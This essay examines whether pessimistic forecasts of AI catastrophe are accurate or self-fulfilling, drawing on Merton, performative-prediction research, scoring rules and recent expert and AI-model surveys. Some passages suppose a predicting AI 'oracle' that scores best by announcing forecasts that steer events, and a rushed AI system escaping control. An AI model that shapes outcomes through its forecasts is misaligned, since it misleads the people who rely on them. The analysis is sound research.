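# Are pessimistic long-term forecasts about advanced AI accurate or self-fulfilling?

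## What do pessimistic AI forecasts claim, and what does it mean to call them self-fulfilling?

Pessimistic forecasters think there is a substantial chance that advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, will cause a catastrophe. Optimistic forecasters think the chance is very low, because they expect AI either to go well or to change the world slowly. People in the field often state their view as P(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, though they differ over what counts and by what date. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, put the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030 above 10 percent, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

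Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher whom the newspaper interviewed, objects that such numbers vary so widely because nobody knows the answer, and that the forecasts do more harm than good. Other critics go further and say that a pessimistic forecast helps cause the disaster it describes. Defenders of the forecasters reply that a warning can prevent a disaster and that silence would be more dangerous.

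Pessimists predict different outcomes, including extinction, loss of control and catastrophe short of extinction. Extinction means that no humans survive. Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways people can no longer correct or stop, which might leave everyone alive. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes a blog post in which Anthropic named this danger when it called for slower AI development worldwide. In forecasting surveys, a catastrophe short of extinction usually means an event that kills at least about a tenth of humanity. People could cause one by misusing AI, without any loss of control. Probability estimates depend heavily on which outcome is meant. 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and other experts rated the death of a tenth of humanity more than five times as likely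 as extinction.

Miao (2025), *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Doom*, is mainly about another pessimistic forecast, mass unemployment. An employer who believes this forecast can stop hiring, which makes it slightly more accurate. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a partisan commentary, claims that this is already happening. Its evidence is a remark by Goldman Sachs that firms are using AI to avoid adding staff, but that would also be true if AI were simply doing the work. Nobody can bring about extinction so directly. From here on, the main subject is extinction, loss of control and mass death, because the argument over doom forecasts is mainly about these.

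### Merton's bank and the looser modern meaning

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with a parable set in 1932. Depositors at a flourishing bank hear a rumor that it is insolvent and line up to withdraw their money. No bank holds enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so every withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a better reason to withdraw too. By the end of the next day, the bank is insolvent. Merton stipulates that it would have survived for many years without the rumor.

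According to Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" and comes true because people who believe it change their behavior. He contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also warns that judging prophets by results can be misleading, because the person who spread the rumor about the bank can cite its closure as proof of having been right all along.

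Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the start can be hard to apply. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd because they think it is violent, and the crowd then fights back. There may be no fact of the matter about whether the crowd was peaceful before the attack. Biggs therefore replaces Merton's condition with a counterfactual test, which asks whether the outcome would have differed if the police had believed something else and acted on it. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened and think the belief merely reflected reality. Forecasts about AI raise the same difficulty, because whether "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040" is false in 2026 depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

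*A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) loosens the idea further by stating it in terms of probability. In its example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins fall his way, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9 percent. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Now Jones leads by nine, and his chance is above 99.9 percent. The broadcast did not guarantee the result, since all ten coins could still fall for Smith, but it would be odd to deny that the prediction helped to fulfill itself. In this looser sense, a forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and the forecast need not have been false beforehand. People who call AI forecasts self-fulfilling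 mostly seem to use the term in this sense.

Real bank runs show why the difference matters. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses records of most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and finds that banks that failed after runs were mostly weak already. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that before deposit insurance, runs commonly brought down insolvent banks but rarely strong ones. Strong banks borrowed from other banks, raised money from their owners or suspended withdrawals until the panic passed. Biggs had already found little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail, even in the Chicago panic of 1932. So the kind of run in Merton's parable is possible but apparently uncommon. More typically, the depositors were right about the bank, and their withdrawals also brought about its failure. Merton's definition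 excludes that case, but the looser one can include it. Showing that AI forecasts influence events therefore does not show that the forecasts are wrong.

A self-defeating forecast is the opposite of a self-fulfilling one, because publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely. Merton calls this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote but does not pursue it. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) takes the standard example from a 1963 paper by the philosopher Buck. An economist predicts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in the price. So many growers believe him and use their land for something else that the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little.

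### Four ways a forecast can turn out

A pessimistic AI forecast can be both accurate and self-fulfilling, or neither. Suppose a well-known forecaster announces in 2026 that AI will cause a catastrophe before 2040. Four histories might follow.

In one scenario, the catastrophe happens but the forecast has no effect on it, just as predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet. Companies already competing for profit build a system that nobody can control, and they would have built the same system in the same year if the forecaster had kept quiet.

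In another scenario, publishing the forecast causes the catastrophe. Officials read that enormously powerful AI is near, conclude that a rival state must not get it first, and fund a crash program that skips most of the testing. The rushed system escapes control, and people remember the forecaster as having been right.

The warning may also prevent the catastrophe. Developers might delay their most dangerous systems, and governments might require tests that catch the fault that would have caused the disaster. The forecaster would then look like an alarmist, much as the economist does when the wheat price holds steady.

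The predicted outcome may also fail to happen because the forecaster was wrong. In that case, the systems were never going to be that capable, or were never hard to control, and nothing anyone did in response made a difference. Kopec's paper opens with an economist whose worthless theory predicts the collapse of a sound bank. The bank survives if he keeps the prediction to himself, but if he publishes it, customers rush to withdraw their money and the prediction comes true, even though the theory is just as bad.

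By 2040 we can see whether a catastrophe happened, but that alone won't tell us whether forecasting it helped cause it, or, if it didn't happen, whether the forecast was wrong or people heeded the warning. Dossier's commentary criticizes alarmists on this basis: if disaster comes, they were right, and if it does not, they claim to have prevented it. The criticism is fair when a forecaster never states what would have happened without the warning. But some forecasts of trouble do fail because people acted on them, so a claim of prevention is not always an excuse.

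Even when a forecast comes true, it may be weaker evidence of the forecaster's understanding than it seems. Kopec illustrates this with three voters, A, B and C, who toss coins to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst's theory is that A will vote for X, so she predicts that X will win. If she keeps the prediction to herself, X wins with probability 3/4 when the theory is true and 1/4 when it is false, so a win is three times as likely if the theory is true. If she announces it and B responds by voting for X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2. A win is then only twice as likely if the theory is true, so it supports the theory less. In other versions of Kopec's example, publishing the prediction makes a win count against the theory, or count more strongly for it. If an AI catastrophe followed years of prominent predictions, historians would therefore need to know how those predictions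 had changed people's behavior before they could judge how well the forecasters had understood AI.

Most real cases will be mixtures. If, for illustration, publishing a forecast raised the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 12 percent, the forecast would be self-fulfilling in the looser sense. The catastrophe would still probably not happen, and if it did, most of the danger would have existed without the forecast. The phrase "accurate or self-fulfilling" therefore conflates the size of the risk without the forecast with how much the forecast changed it. A forecaster who can foresee the reaction may sometimes allow for it and publish a number that remains correct.

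Critics often call doom forecasts both wrong and self-fulfilling, which is consistent in Merton's sense of "self-fulfilling". Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who proclaimed that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system as broadly capable as a person) was close were badly wrong, but still sped up the development they wanted to slow. The two charges become harder to reconcile as the claimed influence grows, because forecasts that make catastrophe much more likely also become less wrong.

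### Predictions and warnings

A forecaster can say "this will happen" or "this will happen unless we do something". The second is a warning, and the forecaster hopes it won't come true. In principle, readers can tell the two apart by their wording, but in practice they often disagree about which one they are reading.

*AI 2027* is the best-known recent attempt at plain prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors published it in April 2025 as a detailed story of the next few years of AI development, with a "race" ending, in which humanity loses, and a "slowdown" ending. They wrote that they were recommending nothing and that their "goal is predictive accuracy". But they also called the story one of many possible futures, invited readers to argue against it, and hoped it would help people steer toward better ones, so it was not a wholly unconditional prediction. In a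 comment reproduced in the essay *Hyperstition* (2025), Saffron Huang, who works at Anthropic, accused them of making frightening outcomes more likely by presenting them as unavoidable and hiding the points at which people could intervene. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, praises the work, but its author considers the race ending the only realistic one and treats the slowdown as an exercise in hope. Huang and the MIRI author disagree about almost everything else, but both read *AI 2027* as offering only one real future, despite its two endings.

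In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of others signed the most famous warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date, and it assumes that people can still reduce the risk. Critics have read this statement and later ones like it as advertising. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* finds it strange that founders describe their own product this way and are then baffled when the public believes them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the technology is, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the whole idea a story that the industry has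 imposed. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls such warnings "doom trolling" and argues that a company that believed them would stop work at once and try to stop everyone else.

These objections are mostly about the speakers' motives. Motives matter for how far to trust someone, but we can infer little from them about a warning's effects. A company might talk of extinction to impress investors and end up persuading a legislature to regulate it, and a sincere scientist might frighten a government into an AI race.

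### Optimists, and the routes from forecast to outcome

Optimistic forecasts can influence outcomes too. Biggs reports experiments in the Israeli army in which instructors wrongly believed that certain trainees were unusually promising, and those trainees did markedly better than others. Similarly, governments that expect an AI safety agreement to hold may be more willing to sign it and keep to it, which would help the agreement hold. Optimism can also defeat itself through complacency. If officials accept that AI will be safe, or that it will arrive slowly, they may put off the testing and planning needed for a safe outcome. Anyone who holds pessimists responsible for the effects of their forecasts should hold optimists responsible too.

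Critics and defenders have proposed several ways a forecast about AI might affect the outcome. One is competition. Merton described two nations that think war "inevitable" and arm against each other until it comes, and Marcus accuses the doomers of speeding up the development of AGI by talking about it as imminent. Another is investment, since Serazio suggests that investors may take a warning of extinction mainly as a sign that the technology is powerful. Forecasts can also act through policy and public attitudes, in either direction. Frightened voters may demand safeguards, but Miao argues that people who think AI too clever to govern will not try to govern it, and Abrams fears that apocalyptic talk is encouraging political violence. The last is training data. Language models learn from human writing, which includes forecasts of AI turning on people, and *Hyperstition* asks whether some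 of those forecasts should stay offline for that reason. This route does not need anyone to believe the forecast, so it fits Kopec's definition, which requires only that publication changed the probability of the outcome, more easily than Harel's, which covers only cases in which someone comes to believe a prediction and acts on it.

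## Can a forecast be correct if publishing it changes the outcome?

If a forecaster privately works out that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent, and companies and governments will act differently once they read that figure, publishing it may make it wrong. It can therefore seem that a published forecast of this kind could be right only by luck. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued something close to this in 1928. According to the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he thought that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it predicted, and that economic forecasting was therefore impossible with theory and statistics alone.

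Morgenstern was too pessimistic. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election predictions from the same year showed that there is often a predicted figure that stays true after it is published.

### The reaction function

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p for some outcome, and the outcome's true probability is r(p) once p is public. The function r is called the reaction function. The forecast is self-consistent if r(p) = p, meaning that p is still correct after people have responded to it.

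Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied elections, in which a forecast may draw voters toward the predicted winner or toward the underdog. They found that at least one self-consistent forecast exists as long as the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the true probability runs up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent. Forecast and truth are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A reaction function is a curve from the left side of the square to the right. It can't start below the diagonal, because no probability is below zero, and it can't end above the diagonal, because none exceeds 100 percent. If the curve is drawn without lifting the pencil, it has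 to meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent.

The argument holds whether people react to a higher forecast by raising the risk or lowering it. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the true probability of catastrophe r(p) = 0.20 + bp, for forecasts up to 40 percent, where b is the strength and direction of the reaction. If b = 0.5, a higher forecast makes catastrophe more likely, perhaps because it sets off a race. Announcing 20 percent makes the true probability 30 percent, and announcing 30 percent makes it 35 percent, so both forecasts are too low. The self-consistent forecast is 40 percent, the solution to p = 0.20 + 0.5p. If b = −0.5, a higher forecast makes people more careful. Announcing 20 percent then lowers the true probability to 10 percent, and the self-consistent forecast is 0.20/1.5, or about 13 percent.

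Finding such a number is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. This is a problem even in the linear example. If the forecaster thinks b is 0.5 but readers are less responsive and it is really 0.25, announcing 40 percent produces a true figure of 30 percent. The self-consistent forecast was about 27 percent. A forecaster of AI catastrophe would have to predict how investors, legislators and rival governments will react, as well as how the technology will develop.

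Later economists disagreed about how often a self-consistent forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a more general model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. The 1954 proof that a self-consistent forecast exists still holds for a single probability with a continuous reaction function. But people's reactions to AI forecasts may not be continuous, since a law passes or fails and a government either launches a crash program or doesn't.

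### Several correct forecasts, or none

Suppose officials ignore any forecast that puts the probability of catastrophe below 20 percent, but a forecast of 20 percent or more frightens them into racing a rival state. The true probability once the forecast is published, r(p), is 5 percent without the race and 40 percent with it. A forecaster who announces 5 percent is therefore right, and so is one who announces 40 percent.

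This reaction function jumps at 20 percent, so it isn't continuous, but it still has two self-consistent forecasts. Continuity guarantees that at least one exists but isn't required. If the jump were a very steep slope instead, the curve would cross the diagonal a third time, near 20 percent, and that crossing would be a tipping point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a smooth example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The self-consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent, and 60 percent is the tipping point. Announcing 55 percent makes the true chance about 54 percent, and announcing 65 percent makes it about 66 percent, so a newspaper that kept correcting its forecast would move further from 60 percent in either case.

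Forecasters usually judge probabilities by calibration, which means that about 40 percent of the events given a 40 percent chance should happen. Across many worlds with the officials just described, forecasters would be perfectly calibrated whether they always announced 40 percent or always announced 5 percent, but catastrophes would be eight times as common with the higher forecast. Good calibration therefore cannot show that a forecast had no effect on the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, makes the same point about statistical tests in general. A forecaster can shape outcomes to match the forecasts, and an observer who sees only the forecasts and outcomes may conclude that the forecaster is just very good at predicting.

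A jump in the other direction can leave no correct forecast. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 40 percent after any forecast below 20 percent, because people are complacent, but only 5 percent after a forecast of 20 percent or more, because they take care. Low forecasts are then too low and high ones too high. Perdomo shows that randomizing can solve this problem, however strongly people react. In this example, the forecaster could publish a figure just under 20 percent with probability 3/7 and exactly 20 percent with probability 4/7. The true chance would then average 20 percent, in line with the forecasts. His method learns the right mixture from a long series of forecasts and outcomes, so it suits a school system predicting which pupils will graduate, but not forecasts of AI catastrophe, for which no such series exists.

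A situation can have one correct forecast or several, depending on how people respond to each other as well as to the forecaster. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In his model, a group with many hermits settles into a stable outcome, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. When almost everyone is a tracker, a fully believed forecast can come true even if no private forecast could have been correct, so the forecaster's main obstacle is credibility. An AI company that speeds up because it expects its rivals to speed up is a tracker.

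### Stable predictions and the best predictions

Computer scientists study this problem under the name "performative prediction". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) starts with a bank that uses a statistical model to estimate borrowers' risk of default. The bank charges high-risk applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. It later trains a new model on the resulting loans, which changes its lending again. The paper describes this process with a "distribution map", which gives the data that would result from each model the bank could use. The map extends the reaction function from one probability to a whole population.

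They then distinguish two standards that are identical when predictions don't affect outcomes. A model is stable if no other model would predict better on the data that its own use produces. A model is optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is tested on the data its own use would produce. For a single probability, with errors measured in the usual way, stable means the same as self-consistent.

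One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version, the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time if the forecaster predicts 50 percent, and each extra percentage point in the prediction raises the true chance by 0.1 points. The stable prediction is about 72.2 percent, because it makes the true chance 72.2 percent too. But predicting 75 percent gives a slightly smaller expected error, even though the true chance is then only 72.5 percent. Exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by more than being 2.5 points off increases it.

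A forecaster can reduce error by understanding the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "learning", or by pushing the world toward a state that is easier to predict, which they call "steering". They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never gives its user a reason to doubt it. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) similarly distinguishes stability, which is judged in hindsight on the data that arose, from optimality, which depends on what would have happened under other predictions.

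Stable predictions can also be very poor. Perdomo's 2025 paper has an example in which the true probability is always one point closer to 50 percent than the forecast. A forecaster can be calibrated only by mixing forecasts at and just above 50 percent, which gives the largest expected error of any strategy. A forecast of 0 or 100 percent would miss the true probability by one point, but its expected error would be about 25 times smaller.

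Perdomo and colleagues also showed that, roughly, a forecaster can find a stable prediction by repeated correction if the outcome responds weakly enough to the forecast. For a single probability, a slope between −1 and 1 is enough. In the linear example with b = 0.5, a forecaster who announces 20 percent and keeps correcting to the resulting true probability will next announce 30, 35 and 37.5 percent, approaching 40. With b = −0.5, the sequence is 20, 10, 15 and 12.5 percent, approaching 13.3. A bank can make these corrections because it sees how thousands of loans turn out, but an AI forecaster never sees the true probability of catastrophe between one announcement and the next.

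### What a forecaster paid for accuracy would announce

A scoring rule grades a forecast against the outcome. The Brier score, one of the most common, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly, as long as their forecasts don't affect events.

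That guarantee fails when forecasts affect events. In the example with two correct answers, a forecaster who announces 5 percent has an expected Brier loss of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and one who announces 40 percent has an expected loss of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. Both forecasts are honest, but a forecaster paid for accuracy has reason to choose 5 percent, which also makes the disaster less likely. The lower forecast scores better only because rare events are easy to predict, and near-certain events are easy to predict too. Suppose the true chance is 30 percent after any forecast below 60 percent, and 95 percent after any higher one. The expected loss is then 0.21 for announcing 30 percent and 0.0475 for announcing 95 percent, so the forecaster scores better by helping to make the disaster almost certain. A forecaster could not collect payment after extinction, but the same incentive exists for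 disasters that people survive.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the trouble goes beyond choosing among honest answers. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they found cases with just one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast has a better expected score. They also showed that, under fairly mild assumptions about the reaction function, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 100 percent. Applying the Brier score to the examples so far, including their bank run, gives these results:

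| Reaction function | Self-consistent forecasts (expected loss) | Best-scoring forecast (expected loss) | True probability after the best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = 0.20 + 0.5p | 40% (0.240) | 0% (0.200) | 20% |
| r(p) = 0.20 − 0.5p | 13.3% (0.116) | 22.5% (0.099) | 8.75% |
| 5% after forecasts below 20%, otherwise 40% | 5% (0.0475), 40% (0.240) | 5% (0.0475) | 5% |
| 30% after forecasts below 60%, otherwise 95% | 30% (0.210), 95% (0.0475) | 95% (0.0475) | 95% |
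| Oesterheld and colleagues' bank run | 10% (0.090), 60% (0.240), 90% (0.090) | 100% (0.054) | 94.6% |

In the self-fulfilling linear case, the forecaster scores best by announcing that there is no danger, although the true chance is then 20 percent. In the self-defeating case, the forecaster scores best by exaggerating the danger. Announcing 22.5 percent frightens people into reducing it to 8.75 percent, and the smaller danger is easier to predict. In the bank-run case, the newspaper's AI would announce that a run is certain, which would make one almost certain. So a scoring rule meant to reward honesty can reward false reassurance or false alarm, depending on how people react.

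Oesterheld and colleagues assume a forecaster who knows how each possible forecast would change the probabilities and cares only about the score. They have in mind a future "oracle", an AI that makes predictions but does not otherwise act. Human forecasters know much less about their own influence, and many have other motives. The possible distortion is also smaller when the forecast has less influence. Under the Brier score, the paper's bound implies that if each percentage point added to a forecast moves the true probability by at most 0.02 points, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event can be off by at most one point. Larger influence gives larger errors. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

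Better scoring rules help only partly. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues built scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one. But these rules must penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and the forecaster still prefers either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can get the best-scoring forecast that close. A prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast, may do better. If each trader has only a small effect on the price, nobody gains much by trying to influence the event, and in Oesterheld and colleagues' model the market price ends up near a self-consistent forecast.

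### Influence is separate from accuracy

Calibration and scores cannot show how much a forecast changed the outcome. A separate measure, influence, is the probability of the outcome if the forecast is published minus the probability if it is not. Influence is positive for a self-fulfilling forecast and negative for a self-defeating one.

Suppose that in the linear examples the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percent if nobody published a forecast. When b = 0.5, the self-consistent forecast is 40 percent, and publishing it raises the chance by 20 points. When b = −0.5, the self-consistent forecast is 13.3 percent, and publishing it lowers the chance by about 7 points. Both forecasts are exactly right. If a forecaster instead publishes 20 percent when b = −0.5, that number is correct for a world without the forecast, but publishing it lowers the chance to 10 percent, so the forecast is 10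 points too high.

Optimistic forecasts also have influence under this definition. If officials in the two-answer example were already frightened and would race unless someone calmed them, the probability without publication would be 40 percent. Publishing a forecast of 5 percent would then lower the probability to 5 percent, an influence of minus 35 points.

The measure also depends on what "without it" means. If another well-known forecaster would have published the same number a week later, the influence of this publication may be close to zero, even though the idea behind it has had a large effect. Critics who say that doom forecasts are self-fulfilling usually seem to mean the combined influence of many forecasts over many years, which is larger than that of any single forecast and much harder to estimate.

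### What should the forecaster report?

A forecaster might report the no-publication figure, the chance of catastrophe if people carried on as though the forecast did not exist. This figure suits a warning because it measures the danger readers need to address. Once it is public, however, no outcome can test it directly. Researchers who worry about manipulative AI oracles have similarly proposed having the oracle predict a counterfactual world that its answer cannot influence. A human forecaster can at least label the figure clearly, so that nobody later judges the forecast wrong because people heeded it and prevented the catastrophe.

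Readers need the self-consistent figure to plan for what will happen. An insurer, for example, cares about the risk after everyone has reacted. Oesterheld and colleagues treat it as the standard of honesty because a forecast far from the truth it produces is of little use for making decisions. But if there are several self-consistent figures, accuracy gives no reason to publish 40 percent rather than 5 percent, and the choice changes how many people are likely to die. A forecaster who knows this and picks 40 percent cannot defend the choice by saying the forecast was correct. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the need for accuracy from the desire to influence events, and notes that some predictions are made to influence them, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk of a disease to help prevent it.

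Conditional forecasts avoid much of the difficulty. In the two-answer example, the forecaster could say that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent without a race and 40 percent with one. Both statements are true whatever the officials do, and by comparing them the officials can see that racing is the mistake. Publication may still change whether a race happens, but that is the purpose of the advice. The method works as long as the forecaster can name the decisions that matter and publication doesn't change the risk with or without a race, for instance by making a race more reckless.

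Incentives can distort conditional forecasts too. Suppose a government will choose a fast AI program over a slow one, for its economic benefits, unless the fast program's risk of catastrophe exceeds 15 percent. The true risks are 12 percent for the fast program and 10 percent for the slow one. If the forecaster reports honestly, the government picks the fast program, and the expected Brier loss is 0.106. If the forecaster claims that the fast program carries a 30 percent risk, the government picks the slow one, and the expected loss falls to 0.09. Nobody will test the false claim, because the fast program never happens. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision maker cannot rely on conditional forecasts of this kind to choose the best action. Others later showed that accurate forecasts are possible if the decision maker randomizes and gives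 every option some chance, though few people would want a government to choose its AI policy at random. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making several forecasters compete, so that one gains only what another loses.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are mostly meant to guide decisions, so conditional forecasts are probably the best choice, with the no-publication figure beside them to show how large the danger is if nothing changes. If a forecaster gives only a P(doom) of 20 percent, readers can't tell whether it already accounts for their reaction. A safe outcome might mean that people listened if the 20 percent is a no-publication figure, whereas a self-consistent figure already includes their response.

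## How likely do forecasters think an AI catastrophe is, and why do they disagree?

In May and June 2026, the median AI expert on a large forecasting panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A catastrophe here means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The institute, a nonprofit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and surveys it about once a month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, and the institute asks superforecasters and the general public the same questions (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

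The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would improve. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a slow scenario, in which AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one. The institute calls this a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is about twelvefold, from 0.08 to 1 percent.

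Most of these forecasters expect AI to cause serious harm. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. But they doubt that AI will kill more than 800 million people.

In September 2026 the institute began collecting forecasts from AI systems as well. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook takes the median forecast of four leading models. According to the project's page, each model searches the web and then submits its probabilities with brief reasons. On September 10 their median for a catastrophe by 2050 was 6 percent, three times the LEAP experts' figure, although the individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. These forecasts are not independent of the human ones, because the models learned from human writing about AI risk and may find the human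 forecasts in their searches. The models do well on ordinary short-term questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists long-term forecasts and forecasts about AI itself among the areas where their ability is still unproven.

In an older study by the institute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed after months of debate. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on particular risks, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 12 percent. Their estimates for extinction, which the organizers defined as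 fewer than 5,000 survivors, were 0.38 and 3 percent.

These forecasts all use nearly the same definition of an AI catastrophe, so we can compare them directly:

| Forecasters (medians) | When they answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
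| Four AI models | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts of 2022 and 2026 are different groups, so the lower figures in 2026 don't show that experts have become less worried.

### Hopes and fears in the same forecast

A much larger number of AI researchers took part in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines reported a 5 percent chance of human extinction. For one of the questions behind that number, respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent.

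Many of them saw a real chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely good one.

LEAP shows the same mixture. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. Rapid progress increases both the potential benefits and the potential harms. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress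 is rapid and 85 if it is slow. So an expert can expect AI to do a lot of good and still think there is a one-in-ten chance that it kills a tenth of humanity.

### What the best-known pessimists and optimists think

Some individuals give much higher numbers than the panels. According to the columnist Tim Harford, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". The Irish Times reported a deadline of 2030 instead, but it may have merged two people. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article (2026) describes a researcher who resigned with a warning and a colleague, still at the company, who responded with the number for the next decade.

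Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The institute's post on its AI forecasters says he has estimated a 25 percent chance of extinction in the next few decades, but his words to Axios need not mean extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

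Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are more certain. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their forecast is conditional, and they wrote the book to persuade governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Someone could agree with them completely and still have a low P(doom) if they expected governments to stop the work in time.

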